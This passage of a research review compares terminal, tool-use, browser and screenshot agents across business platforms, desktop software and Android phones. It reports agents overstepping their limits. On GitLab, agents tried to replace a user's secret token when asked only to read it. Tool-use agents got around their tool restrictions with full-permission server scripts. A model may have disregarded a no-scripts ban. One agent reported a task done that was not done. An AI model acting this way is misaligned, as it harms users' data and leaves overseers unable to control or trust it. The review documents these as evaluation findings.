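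Terminal agents did best when they had to get many details right at once. For example, creating a ServiceNow change request can require setting a dozen fields. A terminal agent sends them all in a single request, while a browser agent fills them in on a form. Some ERPNext tasks involve creating several records that refer to one another, and a terminal agent can pass the identifier of one record into the request for the next.

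Browser agents did best when the website already displayed the answer or had a simple control for the action. Social actions on GitLab, such as starring a project or following a user, take one click. In the reading category, terminal agents listed records without trouble but fell behind on questions that require computation, such as who has made the most commits. GitLab displays these totals, so a browser agent can copy them, but a terminal agent has to reconstruct them from the project's history. Reading and social actions together account for about three quarters of the browser agents' lead on GitLab.

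Impersonation is the most extreme case. It depends on browser cookies, so no terminal agent completed any of the ten impersonation tasks. These tasks make up only 3% of the ServiceNow set, but the effect would be much larger for a company whose staff used the feature every day.

On the chart tasks, browser agents got only 36% right and terminal agents 39%, so access to the rendered chart gave browser agents no measurable advantage. This doesn't fit the explanation that Bechard and colleagues give, which is that values displayed in charts are fundamentally inaccessible to terminal agents, while a browser agent can observe them directly. A model that reads screenshots well might do better, but the study doesn't test one on its own.

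For filtering, the terminal agents' lead of almost seven points could be chance, but they used 34,000 tokens per task against 397,000 in the browser, a difference too large to be chance. Sorting was the only category in which terminal agents used more tokens, apparently because they kept requesting the list again to check its order. It was also the only category in which the better interface depended on the model. Opus scored 22 points higher in the browser, while the other three models scored 12 to 32 points higher from the terminal.

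ServiceNow's API does not cover drag-and-drop editors. Bechard and colleagues give the example of a daily workflow that finds one employee's high-priority incidents and emails him the details. They expect a browser agent to build this in Flow Designer with ordinary clicks. None of the benchmark's 729 tasks involves such an editor, so the study did not measure how often either kind of agent succeeds at this work.

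### Doing the same job ten times

Each of the 33 types of ServiceNow task has ten versions, which involve the same operation with different records and values. Bechard and colleagues could therefore measure how often an agent handles all ten. A company needs this consistency before it can stop supervising a recurring job.

| Model | Task types with all ten versions completed, terminal | The same, browser |
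|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.1% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.6% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.3% | 12.1% |

By this measure, terminal agents were much more reliable with GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and browser agents were somewhat more reliable with the two Claude models. Every agent's reliability was far below its success rate. The Opus terminal agent, for example, completed 78.7% of its ServiceNow tasks but all ten versions of only two in every five task types.

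The agent's failures were concentrated in certain types of task. If it had an independent 78.7% chance of success on every task, it would complete all ten versions of a given type with probability $0.787^{10}$, or about 9%, but it did so for 40.6% of the types. Averaged over the four models, terminal agents completed all ten versions for 69.4% of the catalogue-order types and 55.0% of the record-creation types, but for none of the types that required reading or computing a displayed value. A company could therefore give a terminal agent some of these jobs with much more confidence than its overall success rate suggests.

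With three of the four models, browser agents completed at least one version of every task type. No terminal agent did, because none could impersonate a user.

Faulty commands weren't the main cause of the terminal agents' failures. Sonnet failed 88 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, but API and shell errors were about as common in its successful runs as in its failed ones. It usually recovered from an error message, as the argument from design predicts. Some failed runs ended after very few commands, and others got stuck in loops.

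### Changes that nobody asked for

The verifiers checked whether the agent had made the requested change, but not whether it had changed anything else, so an agent that created two copies of a record would still pass. Bechard and colleagues therefore searched the logs of 2,911 terminal runs and 2,914 tool-use runs for every request to change data.

| | Terminal agents | Tool-use agents |
|---|---|---|
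| Tasks with at least one attempted change | 73.0% | 47.4% |
| Attempted changes per task | 3.30 | 1.23 |
| Attempts that the platform refused | 31% | 2% |
| Extra records on 200 record-creation runs | 2 | 0 |
| Attempted changes on runs that only asked for information | 9 of 465 | 2 of 466 |

Most of the terminal agents' extra requests retried changes that the platform had rejected. Harmful side effects seem to have been rare. In one of the two runs with an extra record, the agent created two problem reports when the user wanted one, but the verifier counted the run as a success.

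The clearest unrequested change was on GitLab, where the task was to read the user's RSS token, a secret code that gives access to a private news feed. With three of the four models, the terminal agent tried to replace the token, which could cut off any program still using the old one. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) lists generating this token among the actions that GitLab offers only through its website. The agents may have tried to replace the token because they couldn't find a way to read it.

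The lower counts for tool-use agents are less reassuring than they look because, on 12 ServiceNow tasks, these agents got around the limits of their tool list by creating scripts that ran on the server with the account's full permissions. Such scripts are harder to audit than ordinary API requests. Bechard and colleagues conclude that companies should control the permissions of an agent's account, because restricting its commands gives little protection.

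The audit can't show whether terminal agents are riskier than browser agents because it left out the browser runs. Bechard and colleagues excluded them because a click that submits a form looks the same in a browser log as a click that opens a menu. They also examined only the requests and didn't compare the platform's complete state before and after. On systems where one change automatically triggers others, a rare mistake could do far more damage than it did here.

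### How far the results apply

Each task was short and took place on one platform. Terminal agents averaged between 7.5 and 13 tool calls per task. Longer tasks would probably widen the gap in cost, because each step costs more than the last when an agent rereads its history, but the effect on accuracy is hard to predict. The study also has no tasks that move information between systems, though such tasks are common in offices.

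All three platforms have extensive APIs, so the results don't apply to old business systems that have none. The browser agent worked largely from text, which gives exact names and values but fills the history with tokens, so a screenshot agent could do better or worse. Bechard and colleagues used Playwright's general-purpose server instead of the computer-use tools that OpenAI and Anthropic provide for their own models. An agent with those tools might have performed quite differently.

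The researchers also work for ServiceNow, whose platform supplied almost half of the tasks. A vendor with a large API has some interest in showing that agents can use it. But they report unflattering results too, including a six-point drop in Sonnet's success rate on ServiceNow tasks when it had access to the company's documentation. They have published the tasks, prompts and code, so others can repeat the comparison.

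Bechard and colleagues answer the objection that the tasks might favor APIs by noting that most of them, 522 of 729 (72%), came from benchmarks built for web agents. This partly answers the objection, because those benchmarks consist of jobs that people do by clicking. But Bechard and colleagues rewrote the instructions and replaced the verifiers, and the choice of platforms with good APIs helped the terminal agents from the start. However, neither interface had a consistent lead on the ERPNext tasks, which Bechard and colleagues commissioned themselves, so there is little sign that they wrote tasks to suit the terminal.

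### The earlier result on WebArena

*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, October 2024) made a similar comparison on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of popular kinds of website. All the agents used GPT-4o. The browser agent read accessibility trees, without screenshots, and completed 14.8% of the tasks. The API agent, which was a terminal agent because it wrote and ran code, completed 29.2%. A third agent with both interfaces completed 38.9%.

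| Site | API endpoints | API agent | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 988 | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Map | 53 | 45.4% | 20.2% |
| Online shop | 556 | 25.1% | 10.2% |
| Shop administration | 556 | 20.3% | 22.0% |
| Reddit-style forum | 31 | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Tasks on several sites | – | 8.3% | 10.4% |

The number of endpoints (addresses that each accept one kind of request) mattered less than whether they covered the tasks, as the map site shows. The forum's API originally had 18 endpoints but none for voting on posts, and the API agent completed 9.4% of the forum tasks, slightly fewer than the browser agent. Song and colleagues then wrote 13 more endpoints, modelled on the real Reddit's API, which doubled the API agent's success rate to 18.9% and put it ahead of the browser agent.

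They also examined 100 tasks by hand. The API agent completed 33, and 50 were impossible with the available APIs. It failed the other 17 because it misunderstood the task or made a faulty request. Some of the 50 may have been impossible because, under WebArena's rules, an agent passes certain tasks only if it has the right page open in a browser. Bechard and colleagues wrote verifiers that accept a link instead.

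The largest change since 2024 is in the browser agents. Song and colleagues illustrated the API's advantage with a task that involved counting one user's commits to a GitLab project. Their browser agent scrolled through the list of commits until it ran out of steps, while three lines of code gave the answer. By 2026, Bechard and colleagues' browser agents did better than their terminal agents on computed totals like this one, because the models found the page where GitLab displays the totals. Across all GitLab tasks, the API agent led by 31 points in the earlier study, while the browser agents led slightly in the later one. The two studies used somewhat different tasks and scoring, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a reversal this large.

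Other results on WebArena also show that browser agents have improved. In *ActionEngine*, Zhong, Faisal and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 on 655 of its tasks. Claude Code, normally a terminal agent, operated a browser through Playwright and completed 82.7%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the model completed 67.3% of WebArena-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, using both page structure and screenshots. The two figures aren't comparable with each other because the tasks and scoring differ, but both are several times GPT-4o's 14.8%.

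The gaps in the websites' APIs have changed much less. In November 2026, *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* gave a similar account of the same sites. The forum's API is enough for only 33% of its tasks. The shop's reports on best-selling items exist only on the administrator's dashboard. The shop's product-search API requires the exact title, so a request for "the makeup removal kit I bought in summer 2022" fails there but works in the website's search box. A better model can't call an operation that the API lacks, although it may find another way to get the information.

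Terminal agents scored much higher than a standard web-agent harness in *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a harder successor to WebArena, but the difference is weak evidence about the interface because the agents used different models. Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 both completed 62.3% of the tasks. The web-agent harness, GenericAgent, completed at most 30.3%, a score it reached with both Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are older or much smaller models.

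An agent can also get much of the terminal's saving without an API. Zhong and colleagues built a system that explores a website in advance and records its pages and controls. For each task, it writes one program that clicks through the site, and normally runs it without calling the model for each click. It completed 91.2% of the 655 WebArena tasks, at an eighth of Claude Code's cost and in less than a third of the time. The savings covered the cost of exploration after 39 to 101 tasks. The system had the most difficulty with tasks that depended on unpredictable search results, where it helps to look at each page before choosing the next step.

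Since both agents in that comparison worked through a browser and used the same model, the saving came from planning the whole task as a program and knowing the site beforehand. The same factors may explain part of the terminal agents' cost advantage on ServiceNow and ERPNext. In a related approach from Microsoft, a terminal agent writes a browser script for each task. This costs an average of $2.37 per task with GPT-5.4, several times what Bechard and colleagues paid to use the same model in a browser, but other agents can reuse the finished script with new inputs.

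## Controlled comparisons on desktop applications

Desktop software is harder for terminal agents than business web platforms are. ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext have large APIs, whereas the makers of drawing, audio and office programs expect most people to use the graphical interface. Two linked studies from 2026 compared terminal and screenshot agents on such programs, and the screenshot agents completed more tasks in both. These screenshot agents received only images of the desktop, unlike Bechard and colleagues' browser agents, which worked largely from text.

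Wei and colleagues built *OpenComputer*, a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in 33 Linux applications. Zhou and colleagues then adapted tasks from it for *GUI vs. CLI*. Four researchers worked on both studies, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

### A comparison that allowed free code

Typical *OpenComputer* tasks include adding commission formulas to a sales spreadsheet, building a linked set of recipe notes and arranging a piano solo for four instruments. The verifier makes about seven checks per task. Wei and colleagues compared the two interfaces on 343 tasks in 14 applications that they considered suitable for both. The terminal agent, Claude Code, could run shell commands, write Python scripts and use ready-made commands for particular applications.

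| Agent | Success rate | Time per task | Time per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, screen | 73.0% | 622 s | 852 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, terminal | 67.2% | 141 s | 210 s |
| GPT-5.4, screen | 75.2% | 288 s | 383 s |

Sonnet completed about 20 more of the 343 tasks with screenshots than with the terminal, a lead of 5.8 percentage points, but took more than four times as long. The standard error is about 2.5 points for each success rate and about 3.5 points for the difference between them, so the lead could be due to chance.

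GPT-5.4 took less than half as long as Sonnet when working by screen. Wei and colleagues explain that it often combined several inputs in one step and did not write out long reasoning. Much of Sonnet's slowness therefore came from how it used the screen, so a fourfold difference in speed is not a fixed property of the two interfaces.

Scoring errors could also explain a gap of this size. The verifiers agreed with human judges on 113 of 120 completed runs, so their error rate was about 6%. These errors would affect the comparison only if they were more common for one interface than the other, but there is some reason to expect this. Wei and colleagues debugged the verifiers on trial runs in which an agent worked on the desktop, so the verifiers may handle files saved by an application better than equivalent files produced by a script.

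### The applications left out

Wei and colleagues removed 19 of the 33 applications, and with them 657 of the 1,000 tasks, to get a set of tasks that suited both interfaces. They described many of their applications as impossible to use meaningfully from a terminal alone. The comparison therefore measures how well a terminal agent does on tasks already selected to suit it.

The excluded tasks were somewhat harder for screenshot agents too, but the overall scores imply that Sonnet still completed about 60% of them using screenshots and GPT-5.4 about 65%. If a terminal agent could do none of them, its 67.2% on the other 343 tasks would amount to only 23% of the whole benchmark, compared with 64.4% for Sonnet using screenshots.

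This worst case is probably much too pessimistic. A month later, Zhou and colleagues gave command-line agents 18 of the same 33 applications, so at least four came from the excluded group. Whether an application suits a terminal depends partly on what commands people have written for it. *OpenComputer*'s project page lists programs as different as the web browser Firefox, the mail program Thunderbird and the photo editor darktable, and all of the benchmark's applications have verifiers that read their data without using the screen.

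In *CLI-Anything*, Yang, Fan and Huang (2026) argue that if a program can inspect a finished piece of work, a program can often create it too. Spreadsheets, diagrams and video timelines, for example, are all files with a known structure. The argument has limits, because reading an application's data is easier than changing it safely. They accept that an agent may still need the screen when the application hides its data, has no commands for the job or needs a window to produce its output, or when the result is visible only as pixels.

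*OpenComputer* has few tasks of that last kind. Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks because their programs couldn't reliably check the results. The programs couldn't reliably tell, for instance, whether an arrow in a diagram visibly joins the right two boxes. An agent that can see the diagram would probably have an especially large advantage on such tasks. The exclusions favored the terminal agent by removing both applications it couldn't easily operate and results it couldn't easily see.

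### A test with supplied commands only

Zhou and colleagues used 440 tasks covering 12 kinds of work. They removed tasks that made sense in only one interface, added others to balance the set and inspected the tasks by hand.

The most important design decision was to ban free-form code. The command-line agents could use the shell to look at files, but they could change the result only with skills, which are prepared commands for each application. If the skills could not complete a task, the agent had to declare it infeasible. Similarly, the screenshot agents were not allowed to open a terminal, a scripting console or a macro editor, even by clicking on it.

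The skills came from CLI-Anything, a project that packages the functions of existing software as commands. Yang, Fan and Huang describe 53 public commands for the 3D program Blender, including ones that add a cube, a material or a camera. These commands edit a project file in JSON, a plain-text data format. A translator turns the file into a Blender script, and Blender renders the image.

| Model | Success, screen | Success, commands | Time, screen | Time, commands |
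|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 456 s | 254 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 346 s | 249 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 245 s | 209 s |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 48.2% | – | 188 s |

Zhou and colleagues found that screenshot agents scored 24 to 35 points higher than command-line agents when both used the same model. They emphasise the best result for each interface, 59.1% by screen and 48.2% from the command line, but this understates the gap because the command-line agent used a newer model, GPT-5.5, which they didn't test by screen.

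The command-line agents were faster per attempt, but they failed so often that they took longer per success. Opus spent about 620 seconds per completed task using screenshots and 1,020 using the command line. GPT-5.5 was the exception among the command-line agents, at 390 seconds per completed task, about half of GPT-5.4's time using screenshots. Short average times can also be misleading, since an agent that soon declares a task infeasible finishes quickly.

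The ban stops agents from bypassing the application with a script, which keeps programming ability out of the comparison. But Zhou and colleagues say their results don't show what agents could do with unrestricted tools.

The command-line agents in this study could not write scripts, as ordinary terminal agents do when they lack a command, so they were closer to tool-use agents. In another study, Bechard and colleagues found that agents with a fixed list of operations did much worse than terminal agents. The ban on scripts greatly affected the spreadsheet results. Any of these models can edit a spreadsheet with a few lines of Python, but GPT-5.4 completed none of the 36 spreadsheet tasks with the supplied commands.

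The supplied commands could reliably produce only 37.6% of the results that the verifiers could check. After Zhou and colleagues repaired them, GPT-5.5's success rate rose to 69.3%. But the commands weren't the only limitation, because GPT-5.5 completed twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4 with the same commands. It may have combined the commands more effectively. It may also have obeyed the ban less strictly, since the researchers imposed it through the agents' instructions.

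Both studies tested Sonnet, so its results give a rough idea of the effect of the ban on free code. Its success rate by screen was 73.0% in the first study and 49.1% in the second, so the second study's tasks were probably harder. Its success rate from the command line fell much further, from 67.2% with free code to 25.2% without. The screen's lead therefore grew from 6 points to 24. The ban is the most likely reason for most of that increase, although the comparison can't isolate its effect because the two studies used different tasks.

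### Which work suited which interface

The table below gives success rates for each kind of work. The numbers of tasks are those that fit the published percentages.

| Kind of work | Tasks | Screen, GPT-5.4 | Commands, GPT-5.4 | Commands, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual design (GIMP, Krita, draw.io) | 51 | 47.1% | 47.1% | 54.9% |
| Audio and music notation (Audacity, MuseScore) | 49 | 73.5% | 20.4% | 42.9% |
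| Notes and references (Obsidian, Zotero) | 49 | 42.9% | 8.2% | 22.4% |
| CAD and 3D (FreeCAD, CloudCompare) | 49 | 46.9% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Graphics debugging (RenderDoc) | 41 | 51.2% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Documents (LibreOffice Writer) | 39 | 51.3% | 5.1% | 64.1% |
| Video and streaming (Shotcut, OBS) | 38 | 60.5% | 36.8% | 60.5% |
| Spreadsheets (LibreOffice Calc) | 36 | 61.1% | 0.0% | 47.2% |
| Presentations (LibreOffice Impress) | 32 | 78.1% | 9.4% | 46.9% |
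| Communication (Zoom) | 20 | 70.0% | 5.0% | 50.0% |
| Game development (Godot) | 19 | 84.2% | 89.5% | 100.0% |
| Web browsing (Chrome) | 17 | 88.2% | 0.0% | 35.3% |

Each row has few tasks, so small gaps mean little. The best screenshot agent led the best command-line agent by a wide margin in web browsing, graphics debugging, presentations and audio. The command-line agent's largest lead was in CAD and 3D work, where GPT-5.5 completed 33 of 49 tasks and the screenshot agent completed 23. The command-line agent also led in documents, visual design and game development, but by five tasks or fewer in each.

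The CAD result also depended on the model. Both Claude models scored more than 20 points higher using the screen than the command line. Game development was the only area where all three models that used both interfaces did better from the command line, and GPT-5.4 did so by a single task.

Zhou and colleagues explain the pattern by what each interface makes explicit. Audio editors and presentation programs show their operations in menus and panels, which guide the screenshot agent. Commands work well when the result is a structured file, even if the work looks visual. One task in draw.io, a diagram editor, requires 12 labelled boxes and at least nine connecting lines. A command-line agent can add each box by name, while a screenshot agent has to place each box, type its label and drag every line.

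The spreadsheet results don't fit this explanation very well. Spreadsheets are among the most structured files, yet agents did better on them using the screen, and GPT-5.4 scored zero from the command line. The quality of the commands for each application probably mattered at least as much as the kind of work. A program's own interface usually lets people do everything the program is for, but a set of commands written for it may leave some functions out. This would also explain why GPT-5.5's success rate from the command line ranged from 10% to 100% across the 12 kinds of work, while GPT-5.4's by screen stayed between 43% and 88%.

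### Why the runs failed

Zhou and colleagues examined 80 failed runs by the best agent on each side and gave each failure one main cause.

Missing or faulty commands accounted for 75 of the 80 command-line failures. In one task, the agent had to change the visible labels of four objects in a FreeCAD file. The supplied command crashed because it tried to read the file as one of CLI-Anything's own JSON projects. The agent found no other command for changing labels and declared the task infeasible. FreeCAD can run Python scripts without opening a window, so an agent free to write code could probably have changed all four labels in a few lines.

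In other cases the command existed but didn't have the expected effect. One Audacity task required a track with four chapter labels. Every screenshot agent created the labels through the menus and saved them, but every command-line agent failed because the available commands didn't reliably write the labels into the project file.

Most of the remaining command-line failures seem to involve details that an application normally fills in automatically. In one task, an agent had to add a sphere with a radius of 15 mm and the label "Planet" to a FreeCAD document. FreeCAD gives each object an internal name as well as a label, and adding a sphere through the menus sets the internal name to "Sphere". The agent used "Planet" for the internal name, so the verifier found no object called "Sphere" and every check on it failed.

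This failure reflects the verifier's design as much as the agent's performance. The instructions never mentioned an internal name, and a user who opened the document might well have been satisfied. A verifier that checks for the application's defaults favors agents that work through the menus, because the menus apply those defaults without the agent having to know them.

Another wrong guess did more harm, leaving Audacity's default sample format unchanged when an agent had to set it to 32-bit float. The supplied commands didn't cover preferences, so the agent picked a setting with a plausible name, `DefaultProjectSampleFormatChoice`. Audacity stores the preference under `Quality/DefaultSampleFormat`, as the number 524293. In the preferences window, the agent would only have had to choose "32-bit float" from a list. Zhou and colleagues class this as hidden application behaviour, and they group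 such cases with missing commands when the skills don't expose the necessary information.

The screenshot agent failed in two ways, one of which was not finding the right control, which happened in 31 runs. One such task was to turn on a blurred, hardware-accelerated background in the video-call program Zoom, and at the end the settings file still had virtual backgrounds switched off. The instructions named the file and its settings, so an ordinary terminal agent could have edited them directly, but the rules prohibited both kinds of agent from doing this.

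In the other 49 runs, the screenshot agent started a suitable procedure but left out steps, did them in the wrong order or stopped too soon. In one Audacity task, the agent had to add three labels at given times and create a text file listing them. It added the labels correctly and opened an export window, then reported that it had finished. The text file didn't exist, which the agent could have discovered by checking the folder.

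The screenshot agents had particular trouble with long tasks. One task asked for a four-page diagram of a software system in draw.io, with 12 boxes, two connecting lines and a name for each page. All the command-line agents completed it. All the screenshot agents failed, and in the runs that Zhou and colleagues describe, they ran out of steps with most of the pages unfinished. The researchers set the step limit, and a higher one might have allowed some of these runs to succeed, though they would have taken even longer.

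To test whether the screenshot agent failed because it didn't know the procedures, Zhou and colleagues added detailed directions to 176 tasks, including menu paths and the order of actions. GPT-5.4's mean time fell from 397 to 315 seconds, but its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, or one task. The agent's main difficulty was therefore carrying out a long procedure accurately, even when it knew what to do.

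The researchers acknowledge that the proportions are approximate. Each run received only one label, but an agent may miss a menu because it doesn't know the procedure, or abandon a procedure because it can't find the menu.

### Terminal agents without the ban

Letting an agent write its own code would remove many of the failures caused by missing commands, but the agent would still need to know which internal name FreeCAD assigns or where Audacity keeps a preference. This may be why the terminal agent in the first study trailed slightly even though it could use Bash and Python. Wei and colleagues suggest that seeing the screen helps to guide many desktop tasks, but they didn't analyse the terminal agent's failures. Zhou and colleagues, who rewrote the study's instructions, report that the originals also described steps in the graphical interface. This probably wasn't the main reason the terminal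 agent trailed, since detailed directions hardly changed GPT-5.4's success rate.

Other tests suggest that the screenshot agents' small lead wasn't due only to chance. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) ran Codex and Claude Code inside the virtual desktops of OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, with no special instructions for using the screen. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 54.0% and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 scored 49.9%. The same models scored about 78% as screenshot agents.

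An audit raised the terminal agents' scores to 71.8% and 68.5%, which leaves the screenshot agents ahead by 7 to 10 points. The screenshot agents' scores were not audited in the same way, so the remaining gap is uncertain. But an 18-point correction is larger than many differences between interfaces, and it shows that a benchmark designed for clicking can measure terminal agents poorly.

*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese technology company Baidu, more directly compared writing free-form code with using the screen. It tested one model, Kimi K2.6, in a system with both a coding agent and a screenshot agent, switching off one or the other. On OSWorld's LibreOffice tasks, the screenshot agent scored 68.9 and the coding agent scored 55.6.

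They then repeated the comparison on 100 longer office tasks, which took people an average of 2.3 hours each. Each task requires a finished document, presentation or spreadsheet. A file scores zero if it fails any basic usability check, such as whether it opens and can be edited. Otherwise it earns a partial score, with deductions for damage to the user's material. The order reversed on these tasks, with the coding agent scoring 14.4 and the screenshot agent 0.8.

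Both results are low, but the scoring is so strict that the best human attempts at each task averaged only 27.8. The screenshot agent produced almost nothing of value. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* attributes this to small errors accumulating over long chains of actions, which also stopped the screenshot agents in the four-page draw.io task.

Task length may not be the only reason for the reversal. One benchmark grades short operations in an application, while the other grades a complete file. The study also tested only one model, Kimi K2.6, which is weak at working from screenshots. It completed only 15% to 22% of the LibreOffice tasks in *GUI vs. CLI*, where GPT-5.4 completed 51% to 78%. A stronger screenshot agent might have scored well above 0.8 on the long tasks, but it would have had to improve enormously to match the coding agent.

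Agents that could choose their method have also tended to prefer the shell for technical work. *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark of scientific software, compares tasks that agents attempted both ways, with 142 runs in a shell and 26 in desktop applications. The desktop runs scored lower, mainly because some agents wrote their code in a graphical text editor. Runs in dedicated statistics programs were slow but showed no clear loss in score, although there were too few to rule one out. Since the agents picked their own methods, some may have turned to an application only after the shell had failed.

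## Controlled comparisons on phones

Phone apps usually offer outside programs even fewer commands than desktop software does. *PhoneCLI* (Jiang, Xu and Huang, 2026) describes phone apps as black boxes for this reason, and most phone agents work from the screen. Gu and colleagues tested terminal agents that never saw the screen, and the best one did at least as well as the best screenshot agent they ran. But the terminal agents used much stronger models and could reach data that Android normally keeps from other programs.

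### Operating a phone by command

The terminal agents controlled virtual Android phones through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB). ADB can also take screenshots and send taps, but the instructions prohibited both.

An agent can change data on a phone in three main ways. It can use a content provider, an interface through which an app shares data such as contacts with other programs. It can send a command to a system service, which matters for settings that must take effect immediately. Or it can edit an app's files or database directly, then stop the app so that it loads the new data when it next opens.

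One task was to copy the recipes that take four hours from a text file into Broccoli, a recipe app. An agent using GPT-5.3 Codex found the file and the app's database, then read the structure of the tables and a few existing recipes. It selected the three matching recipes, inserted them with one command and stopped the app, all in 11 steps. The verifier rejected another run by the same model, which had left two fields as NULL (the database's marker for a missing value) where Broccoli stores empty text.

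### Access that ordinary apps lack

ADB works on a real phone only after the owner turns on a developer setting and approves the connected computer. It can then reach shared files, which is enough to delete a video from the Movies folder. But Android keeps each app's own database private, normally even from ADB. The agents in the study could open these databases because the virtual phones were rooted, which lifted the usual restrictions.

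On MobileWorld, one of the two benchmarks, the terminal agents had even wider access. Some of its apps, such as the social network Mastodon and the workplace chat program Mattermost, depend on a server. The terminal agents could run commands on these servers and query their databases, and their instructions recommended administrator routes that need no password. Ordinary users of a social network don't have this access, and the screenshot agents had only the apps.

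Gu and colleagues therefore tested what an agent can do with administrator access. Their results don't show how well a terminal agent would work on an ordinary phone, where it would probably do much worse on apps with private databases. The researchers also warn that an agent with administrator access would bypass the permission prompts that protect users' data, and would send whatever it read to the company running the model. A screenshot agent also sends private data to the model, but only what appears on the screen.

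### Results on two benchmarks

AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in 20 apps. The 117 MobileWorld tasks in the study are longer on average and more often involve several apps. Each agent attempted every task three times.

| Agent | AndroidWorld success | Steps | MobileWorld success | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal: Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 71.8% | 15.2 | 51.9% | 30.2 |
| Terminal: mini-swe-agent, Sonnet 4.6 | 70.7% | 12.1 | 43.6% | 33.5 |
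| Terminal: Terminus-2, GPT-5.3 Codex | 63.2% | 7.1 | 36.2% | 24.5 |
| Terminal: Terminus-2, MiniMax M2.7 | 55.2% | 14.5 | 16.8% | 32.9 |
| Screen: GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 69.3% | 15.5 | 43.2% | 34.7 |
| Screen: MAI-UI-8B | 68.1% | 18.4 | 26.3% | 39.7 |
| Screen: Qwen3-VL-32B | 57.8% | 17.4 | 13.3% | 25.6 |

Claude Code's lead of 2.5 points over GUI-Owl on AndroidWorld could easily be due to chance. Even if all 348 runs per agent are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points. Claude Code's lead of almost nine points on MobileWorld is more convincing, but terminal agents had access to the servers on that benchmark.

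The best terminal agent saved hardly any steps on AndroidWorld and only about 13% on MobileWorld. Terminus-2 with GPT-5.3 Codex took less than half as many steps as GUI-Owl on AndroidWorld, but completed fewer tasks.

The study gives costs only for the terminal agents, so it can't show which interface is cheaper. On AndroidWorld, Claude Code with Opus cost about $0.55 per task. Mini-swe-agent with Sonnet cost about $0.08 and succeeded almost as often.

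Other screenshot agents have higher reported scores. UI-Venus-1.5 reached 77.6% on AndroidWorld, according to its developers, but Gu and colleagues couldn't check this because the evaluation code isn't public. Such scores need checking because a rerun can give a much lower one. *AndroidFlux* (2026), a study of how phone agents recover from errors, reran the agent FinalRun, which had a reported score of 97.4%, and got 71.6%. One model in the same study scored 48.3% in one Android setup and 23.3% in another, so a difference in scores between studies may have little to do with the agents.

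But some high scores held up better. In *AndroidFlux*'s own runs, MobileRun, a multimodal agent using Gemini Flash 3.0, completed 81.9% of AndroidWorld tasks, ten percentage points more than Claude Code had completed from the terminal.

### How much is possible without the screen

An agent can fail a task because it makes a mistake or because no command can do what the task requires. To separate the two, Gu and colleagues looked for a working sequence of commands, which they call an oracle solution, for every task.

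A separate copy of Claude Code studied earlier attempts at each task and proposed a short solution, which it ran on a fresh virtual phone. If the solution failed, a human reviewer gave general advice, and the agent had up to five tries. The solution had to pass the verifier and work out the answer from data on the phone, without reading the verifier's code or stating a known answer. Three outside professionals then checked each solution, and a single rejection excluded the task.

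By this standard, commands could complete 103 of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks (88.8%) and 101 of the 117 MobileWorld tasks (86.3%). The other 29 tasks fall into a few groups:

| What the task requires | AndroidWorld | MobileWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or recognising photos and videos | 4 | 7 |
| Taking photos or video, or recording sound | 4 | 1 |
| Drawing | 2 | 0 |
| Playing a maze or number game in the browser | 2 | 0 |
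| Details shown only in Google Maps | 0 | 4 |
| Viewing or changing a shopping cart | 0 | 2 |
| Other controls available only in an app | 1 | 2 |

Claude Code completed none of these 29 tasks. The published averages imply that GUI-Owl completed about half of the 13 on AndroidWorld and three quarters of the 16 on MobileWorld. On the tasks that commands could do, Claude Code therefore led by 9 points on AndroidWorld and 22 on MobileWorld, more than its overall lead on each.

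Eleven of the 29 tasks require the agent only to understand an existing photo or video, for example to copy expenses from a picture of a receipt or choose the photo of a sunflower as wallpaper. Many current models can do this, but the rules limited the agents to text. If a command-based agent could also open image files and completed all 11 tasks, the ceiling would rise to about 92% on both benchmarks. Without root and server access, the ceiling would fall, perhaps by a lot.

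The oracle solutions were also short, averaging 3.7 steps on AndroidWorld and 5.6 on MobileWorld. Claude Code took four to five times as many. Much of the difference probably comes from exploration. An agent starting a task has to find out where an app keeps its data and in what form, while the oracle solutions drew on earlier attempts. A terminal agent that remembered this information could be much faster.

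### Tasks chosen to suit commands

Phone benchmark designers usually start from what users do by tapping. They are unlikely to include a request that would take hundreds of taps, even if a user would happily give it to an agent. Gu and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks therefore miss many tasks that agents can do well with commands. They wrote 45 such tasks and tested three terminal agents and three screenshot agents on them.

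| Kind of task | Example | Terminal agents | Screenshot agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk operations (10) | Delete all installation files in Downloads | 73–77% | 33–57% |
| Filtering (10) | List expenses above the user's average | 57–87% | 20–40% |
| Aggregation (10) | Find the three largest spending categories this month | 80–83% | 10–43% |
| Several apps (9) | Find out who sent a text during yesterday's meetings | 26–48% | 0–11% |
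| Hidden device state (6) | List the apps with permission to use the camera | 44–56% | 17% |
| All 45 | | 60.7–68.9% | 22.2–33.3% |

Every terminal agent did better overall than every screenshot agent. Here the terminal agents did save steps, averaging 10.7 per task against 18.6.

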